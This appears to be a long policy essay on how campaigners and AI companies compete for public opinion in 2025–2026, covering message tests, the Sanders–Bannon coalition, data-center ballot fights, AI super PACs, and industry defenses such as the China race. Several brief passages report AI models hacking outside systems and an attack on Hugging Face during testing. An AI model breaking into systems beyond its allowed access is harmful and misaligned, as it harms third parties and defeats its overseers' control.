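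The tests also provide little evidence about whether the messages have lasting effects or change behavior. Participants answered during or soon after a message, and there was no long follow-up like the one for the antismoking campaign "truth", so a strong reaction could have faded within a week. Nobody in the AI tests had to sign a petition, call a politician or give up a chatbot. Most participants judged each message without hearing a reply from the industry. The British comparison between arguments for regulation and for innovation is an exception, but participants chose between short statements and did not hear a real debate.

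Organizations that want to change public opinion ran most of the tests that compare campaign messages. FrameWorks and Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners or work for groups that campaign, and *UK Compass* comes from people who do the same. Engagious does not say who paid for its research. University researchers ran the experiments on humanlike language, environmental messages and proposals for regulation, and they found smaller effects on blame and policy than the campaigners' results might lead readers to expect.

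This difference probably has more to do with what the tests measure than with bias. Advocates mostly ask people which message they find most persuasive, while the academic experiments measure whether people's opinions change after they read something. A message can easily beat the others in the advocates' tests and still change few minds. Advocates also have a strong interest in accurate tests, because spending money on the wrong message hurts their own campaigns.

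## Populist right and progressive left as audiences

Elections and votes in Congress are a harder test of a message than surveys, because people have to weigh AI against everything else they care about. In 2026, American AI companies faced accusations from right-wing populists, who see a corrupt elite ruling over ordinary people, and from left-wing progressives, who want government to curb corporate power. Like the coalition behind the Nye Committee, the two groups target the same companies for partly different reasons.

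### What the right holds against the companies

One complaint on the right is censorship. In February 2024 Google's Gemini generated images of German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian, and Google suspended the feature. Many conservatives saw this as proof that AI companies build progressive politics into their models. President Trump responded in July 2025 by ordering federal agencies to avoid "woke" AI. That remedy is meant to change the product and leaves the companies free to grow.

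Some conservatives also have concerns about AI rooted in family and faith. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, opposed a 2025 plan to stop states from regulating AI. That May, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump that they welcomed AI tools that could help cure diseases, but not autonomous machines that are smarter than humans and that nobody knows how to control.

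The complaints about work and about rule by oligarchs usually appear together. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley told a conference of national conservatives that AI was working against the working man and helping to install a rich and powerful elite. Steve Bannon, a podcast host and Trump's former chief strategist, has made similar attacks. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*, he has put aside his disagreements with the left over issues such as immigration because "none of that other stuff is going to matter" if the country gets AI wrong.

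Trump has pushed hard for data centers and against regulation, which is awkward for an ally like Bannon. Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026) reports that Bannon criticizes Trump's approach but blames the tech companies for it. This lets his listeners be angry about the policy without turning against the president.

### What the left holds against the companies

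Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, the best-known progressive critic, says "many of the right-wing people have the same concerns that I have". The Jerusalem Post lists these shared concerns as job losses, surveillance, distrust of big tech, and the power and water that data centers use.

Sanders published a report in October 2025 estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American workers within ten years. His staff used ChatGPT to help produce the estimate, which makes it poor evidence, but his remedies don't depend on it. He wants a 32-hour week without a pay cut and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. Both would redistribute the gains from AI, something the populist right seldom proposes.

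Critics of surveillance often cast companies other than frontier AI developers as the villain. In June 2025, for example, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and other Democrats questioned Palantir, a data company that sells software to government agencies, about reports that it was helping the government build a searchable database of Americans' tax records.

Data centers bring together most of the left's complaints. In *Elected Officials Face Reckoning Over Their Collusion With Big AI*, Jordan and Armas (2026) describe protests in August 2026 that drew more than a thousand people across the country. Stephanie Jordan opposes a computing center for nuclear weapons research near Ypsilanti, Michigan, and Mary Armas is a high school student who says AI has hijacked her classroom. They write that they aren't afraid of AI, but are "just not buying the version of AI these corporations are peddling".

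Data centers also give campaigners a grievance that people can see from the road and may notice in their electricity bills. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, blamed politicians as much as companies. He said that rural counties understood that "the same people who are closing our schools" were also giving billions to data centers (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

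### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, Sanders and Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute organized in Washington. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the week before. AI-related shares had fallen worldwide the day before the assembly, after leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace.

*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying that regulating AI is neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". He said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and told AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want strict rules. Bannon, who spoke after him, said, "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore."

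They disagreed about the Chinese government, which Sanders treats as a partner in limiting AI companies and Bannon treats as a second villain. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wants to cut China off from American technology, with "no chips, no black marketed chips", before turning to rules at home. The two plans are hard to combine, since China has less reason to sign a treaty with a country that is trying to hold back its AI industry, though the United States did sign arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting technology exports to it.

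Curi reports that speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what they should be. The signers of November's statement against Anthropic also disagreed about remedies.

### Whether joint votes followed

The biggest joint vote came in July 2025, more than a year before the assembly, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip Trump's budget bill of a measure that discouraged states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Bannon and many progressives had campaigned against the measure. Such a coalition can block a measure more easily than it can pass one, because its members don't have to agree on a replacement.

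They have had less success with new laws. Bannon backed Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's proposed ban on new data centers, but he did not win over Republican lawmakers. By early September 2026, the Senate bill had no co-sponsors, and the House version had 14, all Democrats. Other bills on AI regulation, chip exports and data centers' energy use had support from both parties and had made progress, but none had become law.

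At the assembly, Sanders announced another bill, which would ban the development of superintelligence. His partner on the bill was Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so this proposal also began on the left. Casar said, "we are closer than ever to breaking the dam on serious AI protections".

### Billionaires as a common villain in Britain

The best evidence that one accusation can appeal to both sides comes from Britain. The survey behind *UK Compass* asked people in December 2025 to choose between two goals: to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" or to "encourage and support business and engineers to drive growth". Overall, 63.5 percent chose the first and 27.1 percent the second. The Greens are on the left and Reform UK is on the populist right:

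| Goal chosen, by voting intention | Green | Labour | Reform | Conservative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the power of billionaires | 90% | 62% | 55% | 47% |
| Help business and engineers | 6% | 31% | 34% | 49% |
| Undecided | 4% | 7% | 11% | 4% |

The researchers' own figures suggest that this isn't the only frame they tested that bridges the divide between Green and Reform voters, although they say it is. Only 10 percent of the public preferred voluntary industry guidelines to stronger AI laws, while 23 percent planned to vote Reform, so most Reform voters can't have preferred the guidelines.

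The result also does not show that these voters accept the charge that AI companies are risking a catastrophe. Neither option in the question mentions AI, and people are likely to object to anything described as "unchecked power". Someone can want to limit billionaires because of their taxes, newspapers or party donations without ever having thought about AI.

Campaigners would also have trouble uniting the two audiences if they named a billionaire. Forty-four percent of Reform voters viewed Elon Musk favorably, compared with 3 percent of Green voters. Foreign companies might be a safer target. The public's opinion of "AI technology companies" was negative by 24 points, and of "US AI technology companies" by 33 points. But a campaign against American companies would not work in the United States, where Bannon wants to keep American technology for Americans.

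People who dislike billionaires in general may not support every policy aimed at them. In the American elections of November 2026, Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. But Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, reports that a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing the day after the vote.

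### How American partisans differ

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with countries like China, and Democrats more about the environment.

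These answers suggest that messages about workers and human control can reach both sides, while messages about pollution would mainly reach Democrats. But the questions are an easy test because people can call everything important, and about half of adults also called technological innovation highly important.

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Twenty-three percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Associated Press reporters Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders (2026) add in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of the people in each party thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

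On AI, the parties in Congress differ mainly over data centers. Newsweek rated members from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) on five subjects. The party averages were close on safety, regulation, national security and jobs, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Republican politicians were more favorable to data centers than many of their own voters, since seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed an AI data center in their community.

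### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, and anger over data centers helped shape key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers and backed a ban or other restriction in 40 of them, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, where several towns banned data centers outright. The results were lopsided, though places that put such a question on the ballot were probably more hostile to data centers than average to begin with.

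Candidates attacked their opponents over data centers. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and accused him of giving $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires". Husted had sponsored a bill to keep data centers from raising household electricity costs, but it failed to pass, and he lost his seat. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated the Republican senator Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline".

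Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers. "This election was about costs and corruption," said Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant. Brown and Andrews made AI part of that argument by attacking subsidies and the cost of living, and a voter could agree with all of it without having an opinion about superintelligence.

The day after the election, Newsweek counted 15 House Republicans who had lost and found that 13 of them were AI boosters. This does not show that they lost because they supported AI, since many Republicans are boosters and most of the losers in a bad year for the party would be boosters anyway. A fair test would compare boosters with skeptical Republicans in similar districts.

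Exit polls suggest that data centers had a more modest effect on voting. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but they still voted overwhelmingly for their own party.

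The climate group Climate Power published an exit poll more favorable to Democrats, which gave them a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The group has an interest in persuading Democrats to keep campaigning on the issue.

### What the AI super PACs got for their money

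A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in this election cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

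Their biggest fight was the Democratic primary in June for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. An advertisement from Leading the Future's side attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which sells software to immigration agents. It used a progressive complaint about surveillance against a candidate who wanted to regulate AI. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters opposed regulation.

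After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Donating in safe seats is also a cheap way to win allies. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes cryptocurrency super PACs giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards loyalty and improves the committees' success rate.

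Candidates backed by AI money did badly in the contested races. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham in South Carolina, by Stan's count. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advertisement that praised AI but warned that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The advertisement tried to separate right-wing voters from left-wing critics of AI by casting the two politicians, instead of the industry, as the villains. Senator Roger Marshall, the Republican the group supported, lost, but it spent only $81,000 on the race, too little to test the message.

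The safety side had mixed results too. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts Democrat Manny Rutinel's victory in Colorado as a win for the safety side, because Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent. But Public First also spent $960,000 to help an Alabama Republican win his primary, and he lost in November. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. The simplest explanation is that it was a good year for Democrats.

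AI companies' political spending may still have hurt them by making them look like the oligarchs their critics describe. In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the election, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned that tech executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

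### Who resists the charge

People who use AI like it more than people who don't. In the British survey, 31 percent of people who had used AI tools were excited about AI's future, compared with 11 percent of those who had not. Thirty percent of people in large urban areas were excited, compared with 14 percent in rural areas. Londoners and people with degrees were also more enthusiastic than average. Richer people probably are too, since they are more likely to have degrees and jobs in which AI is useful.

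Support for AI is mixed within each of these groups. Sixty-three percent of British graduates were concerned about AI. Among those the researchers call "Pragmatic Sceptics", 82 percent had used AI and 81 percent were concerned about it. Ethnic minority respondents were nearly twice as likely as White British people to be excited about AI, but 79 percent of them wanted strong regulation.

In Britain, concern rises with age, from 63 percent among people aged 18 to 24 to 78 percent among those over 55, but the AP-NORC poll found more concern among Americans under 30 than among those over 60.

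Pro-business conservatives are the clearest opponents of the anti-billionaire frame, as the British Conservatives' even split suggests. In the United States, Trump made their argument in August when he wrote that a community would refuse data centers only if it wanted to be "backwards and poor". But they may not be very politically active. In the British survey, 45 percent of "Market Optimists", the only group that leaned toward innovation over regulation, had taken no political action in the past year, while 57 percent of "Alarmed Populists" had signed a petition.

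Outside the West, the accusation may have a smaller audience. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. But the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Brazilians were among the most worried people in the 25 countries it surveyed. People who are excited about AI may also want it regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg found strong support in Brazil, China and India for regulating AI.

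News coverage differs in a similar way. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used AI models to identify the moral of 8,924 English-language news articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between 2022 and 2024. North American articles were more likely to carry morals about risk, exploitation and greed, and less likely to carry ones about progress and cooperation. However, North American news was more negative about other subjects too. Its AI articles were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but only 5 points more likely after the researchers controlled for the articles' general tone. American readers may therefore see AI cast as a villain partly because their news is more negative in general. English-language newspapers are also a poor guide to what most people in China or India read.

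### When distrust of government gets in the way

People who are angry at AI companies do not necessarily want the government to regulate them. In Britain, 80 percent of the public distrusted the government's ability to control AI, including 48 percent who did not trust it at all. Rory, a health service clinician in a focus group, said that Labour's position on AI "was written by the tech industry". Someone who believes this would expect the companies to capture a new regulator too.

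*UK Compass* argues that this distrust determines which party voters worried about AI move toward. Those who think government can still be made to act move toward the Greens, who demand strong rules. Those who have given up on government move toward Reform, which offers them a way to reject the whole establishment. For this second group, the villains are the politicians who failed to stop the companies rather than the companies themselves, and the remedy is to vote those politicians out rather than to regulate.

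The regional figures support this only weakly. London had low distrust and a small rise in support for Reform. But support rose by 21 points in Scotland, where 51 percent had no trust in the government on AI, and by only 11 points in the East Midlands, where 64 percent had none. The survey's groups fit the theory better. Forty percent of the "Pragmatic Sceptics", who think the system can be fixed, were switching to the Greens, while the "Disengaged Traditionalists", who have lost faith in it, tended to choose Reform. However, those groups also differ in how much they use AI, and people also choose Reform for other reasons, such as immigration.

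Despite their distrust, 85 percent of the same British public asked for stronger laws. Chioma, a policy researcher in a focus group, said only government can make rules, so people have to "demand that government become capable of making the rules". Distrust may do more damage later, when a politician promises a particular law and voters don't believe it will work.

American voters could avoid part of this problem with the local measures on data centers, because they imposed the restrictions themselves instead of relying on Washington. Local restrictions work for land, water and noise, but testing an AI model before its release takes experts and legal powers that a town council doesn't have. Campaigners who want such tests still have to persuade people to trust a regulator.

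## How industries answer: personal responsibility, energy access and the race with China

Industries rarely deny all of a moral accusation. Cigarette makers eventually admitted that smoking causes disease, but said that smokers had chosen to smoke. Coal companies point to the benefits of electricity for the poor, and AI companies warn that China will pull ahead if the United States holds them back. Such arguments can shift the blame, set a benefit against the harm or make the proposed remedy look dangerous.

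### Personal responsibility

When an industry appeals to personal responsibility, it blames customers for the harm rather than denying it. White, Oliffe and Bottorff (2013) write in *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* that the tobacco industry has emphasized individual choice since smoking became a health concern in the 1950s and 1960s. This argument depends on the idea that anyone with enough willpower can quit, because a smoker who can't stop is no longer choosing to smoke.

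Testifying under oath, tobacco executives presented their companies as suppliers of information to adults, who then made up their own minds. Researchers studied 95 transcripts, obtained between 1994 and 2001, of testimony by 14 senior figures from six cigarette companies and the Tobacco Institute. Steven Goldstone of R.J. Reynolds agreed that "the cards have to be on the table to exercise free choice".

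The tobacco executives said that information about the risks of smoking had been public for years, though some of them still disputed what it showed. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard testified that he was not convinced that smoking caused disease, but that smokers had plenty of information and could decide for themselves. When a lawyer asked James Morgan of Philip Morris whether he wanted customers to rely on what the company told them, Morgan rejected the word "rely". In the federal case they lost in 2006, the companies argued that their statements could not have changed what smokers did, because smokers did not look to cigarette makers for health information.

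The foundation behind the "truth" campaign helped pay for this research. The researchers read only the testimony of top executives, who were trying to win lawsuits, and chose which passages to stress, but the contradictions are in the executives' own words.

The personal responsibility defense is partly true of smoking. Millions of people have quit, and about 97 percent of American adults know that smoking can cause lung disease, though only 56 percent know it can cause blindness. But *Identifying misleading corporate narratives*, a study of Philip Morris International's publicity, cites research in which around 90 percent of smokers in four countries wanted to quit and regretted having started. That is hard to reconcile with a free and informed choice.

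The personal responsibility defense worked in court for about four decades, and tobacco companies paid smokers no damages in that time. In 1988 the jury in Rose Cipollone's case decided that she was 80 percent responsible for her own illness. The states' lawsuits of the 1990s got around this defense. Many smokers also accept the argument. In focus groups described in *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, one man said he couldn't blame the companies because "I still have the ultimate choice". Another told a woman who thought the same that she had never had a real choice, because she "didn't know" what she was smoking.

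Tobacco companies still use the personal responsibility argument, now to sell newer products. *Tobacco industry messaging around harm* covers the press releases and annual reports of two large companies from 2011 to 2021. It describes how they promised smokers a choice of products with different levels of risk, which makes smokers who stay with cigarettes seem solely to blame. According to *Corporate practices and health*, carmakers similarly blamed crashes on drivers rather than on vehicles or roads.

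In the mid-2000s BP ran advertisements asking people how big their carbon footprint was, and its website offered a calculator. Academics had developed the ecological footprint in the 1990s, but BP's advertising helped make "carbon footprint" a household phrase. A footprint is a fair way to compare a frequent flyer with someone who stays at home, but it assigns the emissions from burning oil to the people who burn it and none to the company that pumped it. In 2021 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, both critics of the industry, used software to compare 180 ExxonMobil documents and found that the company stressed consumers' demand for energy much more in its newspaper advertisements than in its internal and scientific papers.

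The effect of such advertising on public opinion is less clear. In experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a minor measure that enrolled households in green electricity by default. Support fell less when people learned how little the minor measure would achieve. This suggests that small measures can reduce support for larger ones, but the researchers did not test messages about personal guilt.

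AI companies point to misuse and their terms of service, as OpenAI did when it told a court that Adam Raine had broken its rules. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real women and children. Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. People who make such images are to blame, but the women in the pictures had never agreed to xAI's terms. The company restricted the feature within two weeks.

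### When bystanders bear the risk

A customer's choice can excuse a company only for harm to that customer. The West German cigarette industry once used this limit to its advantage by comparing tobacco with illegal drugs. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising in West Germany, quotes an industry statement that conceded smoking might be a serious danger, but only to the individual, and argued that drugs created problems for all of society.

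Research on secondhand smoke undermined that distinction. In 1978, before most of that research was done, the polling firm Roper warned the Tobacco Institute that concern about nonsmokers was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced. Roper was largely right, as governments later banned smoking in aircraft, offices and restaurants, though adults could still smoke elsewhere.

Almost everyone harmed in an AI catastrophe would be a bystander. Terms of service bind only the person who accepts them. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus, the company could fairly say that the terrorist was guiltier, but the victims would have had no say in what either of them did. OpenAI had no customer to blame for the attack on Hugging Face, because it was testing its own models.

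### Energy access

In February 2014 the coal company Peabody Energy launched a publicity campaign called Advanced Energy for Life. The company argued that the world's most urgent crisis was a lack of energy, and that coal could end it. This argument makes people without energy the victims, and if cheap fuel saves lives, those who want to keep it in the ground are the ones doing harm.

Chris Wright made the argument as head of Liberty Energy, a fracking company, and continued to make it after becoming US energy secretary in February 2025. The next month he told a conference on African energy that Western warnings against coal were nonsense.

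The evidence that poor people need more energy is strong. No country has become rich while using very little energy. China relied mainly on coal as it brought electricity to nearly everyone, and by the World Bank's count almost 800 million Chinese people left extreme poverty over four decades. Farm reform and trade also contributed to this fall in poverty.

Wright's best example is cooking. About two billion people cook over wood, charcoal, dung or similar fuels, and the World Health Organization attributes roughly three million early deaths a year to the smoke. Bottled gas, a fossil fuel, is one of the quickest remedies. In the International Energy Agency's 2023 plan to bring clean cooking to every household that lacks it, nearly half of those households would get bottled gas. The agency still expected total greenhouse gas emissions to fall, because open fires are inefficient and use up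 forests.

Critics reply that poor countries can get energy without coal. Solar power was expensive when the Peabody campaign began, but in many places it is now cheaper than power from a new coal plant. Most of the roughly 700 million people without electricity live in sub-Saharan Africa, often far from any power line, so a large power station wouldn't help them until someone built the lines. A rooftop panel can light a house and charge a phone, but as defenders of fossil fuels rightly point out, it can't run a steel mill. Poor people are also the most exposed to droughts and floods. In 2015 the World Bank estimated that climate change could push more than 100 million people into poverty by 2030.

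The argument also supports some fuel sales much better than others. The development researcher Todd Moss has calculated that if sub-Saharan Africa, excluding South Africa, tripled its electricity use with natural gas alone, world emissions would rise by at most about 1 percent. That is a good reason not to lecture Malawi about gas, but it doesn't justify continuing to burn coal in the United States, where power plants bought most of Peabody's coal.

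Peabody's campaign had little measurable effect. In August 2014 Britain's advertising regulator ruled that one of the campaign's advertisements had used the phrase "clean coal" misleadingly. Two years later Peabody was bankrupt, for reasons that had little to do with its publicity. But by 2025 the American energy secretary was making the campaign's argument.

### Promised cures

AI companies likewise respond to concerns about risk by pointing to future benefits. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The tobacco industry also argued from benefits, though it had far smaller ones to point to. According to Landman, in the 1990s it recruited academics to a group called ARISE, who argued that smoking, like tea and chocolate, was good for health because it relieved stress.

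AI has already produced real benefits. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and biologists use it routinely. But AlphaFold is a single-purpose tool, not a superintelligence. Many people who want to ban superintelligence would happily keep tools like it, so companies that promise cures have to show that those cures require the more dangerous systems.

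The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was warning about superintelligence before most of these companies existed, made a stronger version of the argument in 2026. He wrote that everyone alive today will otherwise die of age or disease, so building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than Russian roulette. In his models, people now living should often accept a high chance of catastrophe in return for much longer lives. He counted only people who already exist, and the result changes if future generations matter too. Unlike a surgical patient, someone who would rather live out a normal lifespan also has no way to refuse.

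The public seems unconvinced so far, judging by the American focus groups that doubted a techno-optimist script.

### The race with China

Technology companies were using China as a defense before the current AI boom. In April 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing. They included a reply in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook, which was that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. AI companies and their allies have since drawn very different conclusions from the same rivalry:

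| Who | What competition with China was said to require |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | The right to train on copyrighted work, without which the race would be "effectively over" |
| Leading the Future, the industry-funded super PAC network | Light national rules in place of state laws |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell more chips to China, so that Chinese developers stay dependent on American technology |
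| Anthropic | Tighter limits on selling chips to China |

Nvidia and Anthropic can't both be right, and each asked for a policy that suited its business. Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want to buy them. Self-interest doesn't make either argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the policy separately from the fear of losing the race with China.

The Trump administration made the race official policy. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes the plan of July 23, 2025, and its three accompanying orders, one of which sped up data center construction. The plan, titled *Winning the Race*, opens in the copy posted by Chiang with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that in May 2026 Trump's adviser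 David Sacks called unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to American innovation and said that winning required clearing away "bureaucratic hurdles".

Trump's remarks softened a little in the autumn. In September he promised not to "stifle" AI, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.

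The argument behind all this has four steps:

1. Someone will soon build extremely powerful AI, whatever the United States does.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage.
3. The Chinese government would use that advantage worse than the United States would.
4. Rules on American companies would slow them down and leave Chinese companies alone.

The conclusion is that restraint would make the world more dangerous. Someone can argue this and still admit that the companies are imposing a risk, because the claim is only that restraint would create a bigger one. The third step has real support, since the Chinese government censors its citizens and watches them closely. But the argument assumes that whoever builds the AI will control it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters which country built it, so the argument works much better against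 worries about tyranny than against worries about extinction.

A treaty would remove the fourth step, because both countries would slow down together. The hard part is detecting violations. The largest AI models need huge data centers, which are difficult to hide, but developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. The United States has also rejected the idea. In February 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke against global governance of AI at a summit in India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He repeated the point at the United Nations in September. China proposed an international organization for AI cooperation in 2025, though the proposal did not commit it to anything. Later in 2026 both countries did endorse a G20 framework on AI, but it is nonbinding and favors light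 regulation, so it requires almost nothing of them.

Export controls are meant to slow China so that American companies can be careful without falling behind. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but some still get through, and the controls give China a reason to build its own. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip if the government got a quarter of the revenue, even though his government believes the race will settle the balance of power.

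Other critics doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence. Its national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. But a month later, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba named superintelligence as a goal. China is competing in AI, but there is less evidence for American companies' claim that its government is racing toward superintelligence.

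The race argument has worked better on officials than on voters. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. Officials have not always followed the argument, though. The Senate voted 99–1 to let states keep regulating AI. The advertisement against Alex Bores was about Palantir, perhaps because Leading the Future's side doubted that New York Democrats would turn against a candidate over China.

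### "Race" and "journey" in political language

Daniel Stone, a researcher at Cambridge, studied how the language of an AI race spreads. In *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), he analyzed about 300,000 words on AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Much of it came from legislative committee meetings and public comments on social media. He sorted the metaphors into 22 families, which he calls narrative frames.

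Industry speakers mostly described AI as a race. This metaphor implies that the prize is obviously worth having and that the race has already begun. Rules are there to stop cheating, the public is there to cheer for its champion, and nobody asks whether to hold the race at all. Civil servants preferred to describe a journey, with steps, milestones and a path, but seldom said where it led. Stone thinks legislators therefore hear officials and companies as agreeing, with only the companies naming a destination.

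Advocates and academics often used the language of war, which needs an enemy. Some named Zuckerberg or Altman, and others named AI itself. Stone argues that most people distrust the companies but don't find them evil enough for a war, so they settle on a foreign state as a more plausible enemy and then want an American or British champion to win. If he is right, campaigners who raise the alarm without a believable villain are helping the industry.

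The theory is clever, but there is little evidence for its last step. Stone did not test whether hearing about a war makes people think of China, and people who comment on committee hearings are not typical of the public. He infers from companies' consistent use of their metaphors that they choose them deliberately. But in his own example of race language, Amodei was arguing for oversight when he told senators that testing should happen at "regular checkpoints".

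Stone also relies on an experiment in which people who read a description of crime as a beast wanted more policing than people who read a description of it as a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in 2014, though the original researchers later reported small effects. Stone's group, Diffusion.Au, later co-wrote *UK Compass*, which advises campaigners to name a villain.

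### The responsible developer and the White House Accord

Companies can also reply that the danger is real and that they are the right ones to handle it. In January 1954 American cigarette makers published a "Frank Statement" in hundreds of newspapers. They called their customers' health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" and promised to pay for research, but then spent decades disputing what the research found.

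AI companies have given their promises a more official form. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of control:

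- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and that keep it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
- A committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

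The part about break-ins responds to that summer's incidents. But the Accord creates no legal duties and sets no consequences for companies that ignore it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu notes that on the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

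Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. Under the Accord, a company hires its own auditor and can presumably replace it. September's letter to the Senate had asked for binding rules instead. The government also has not published the voluntary framework under which officials review new models. On September 9 a coalition asked Trump to release it, according to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

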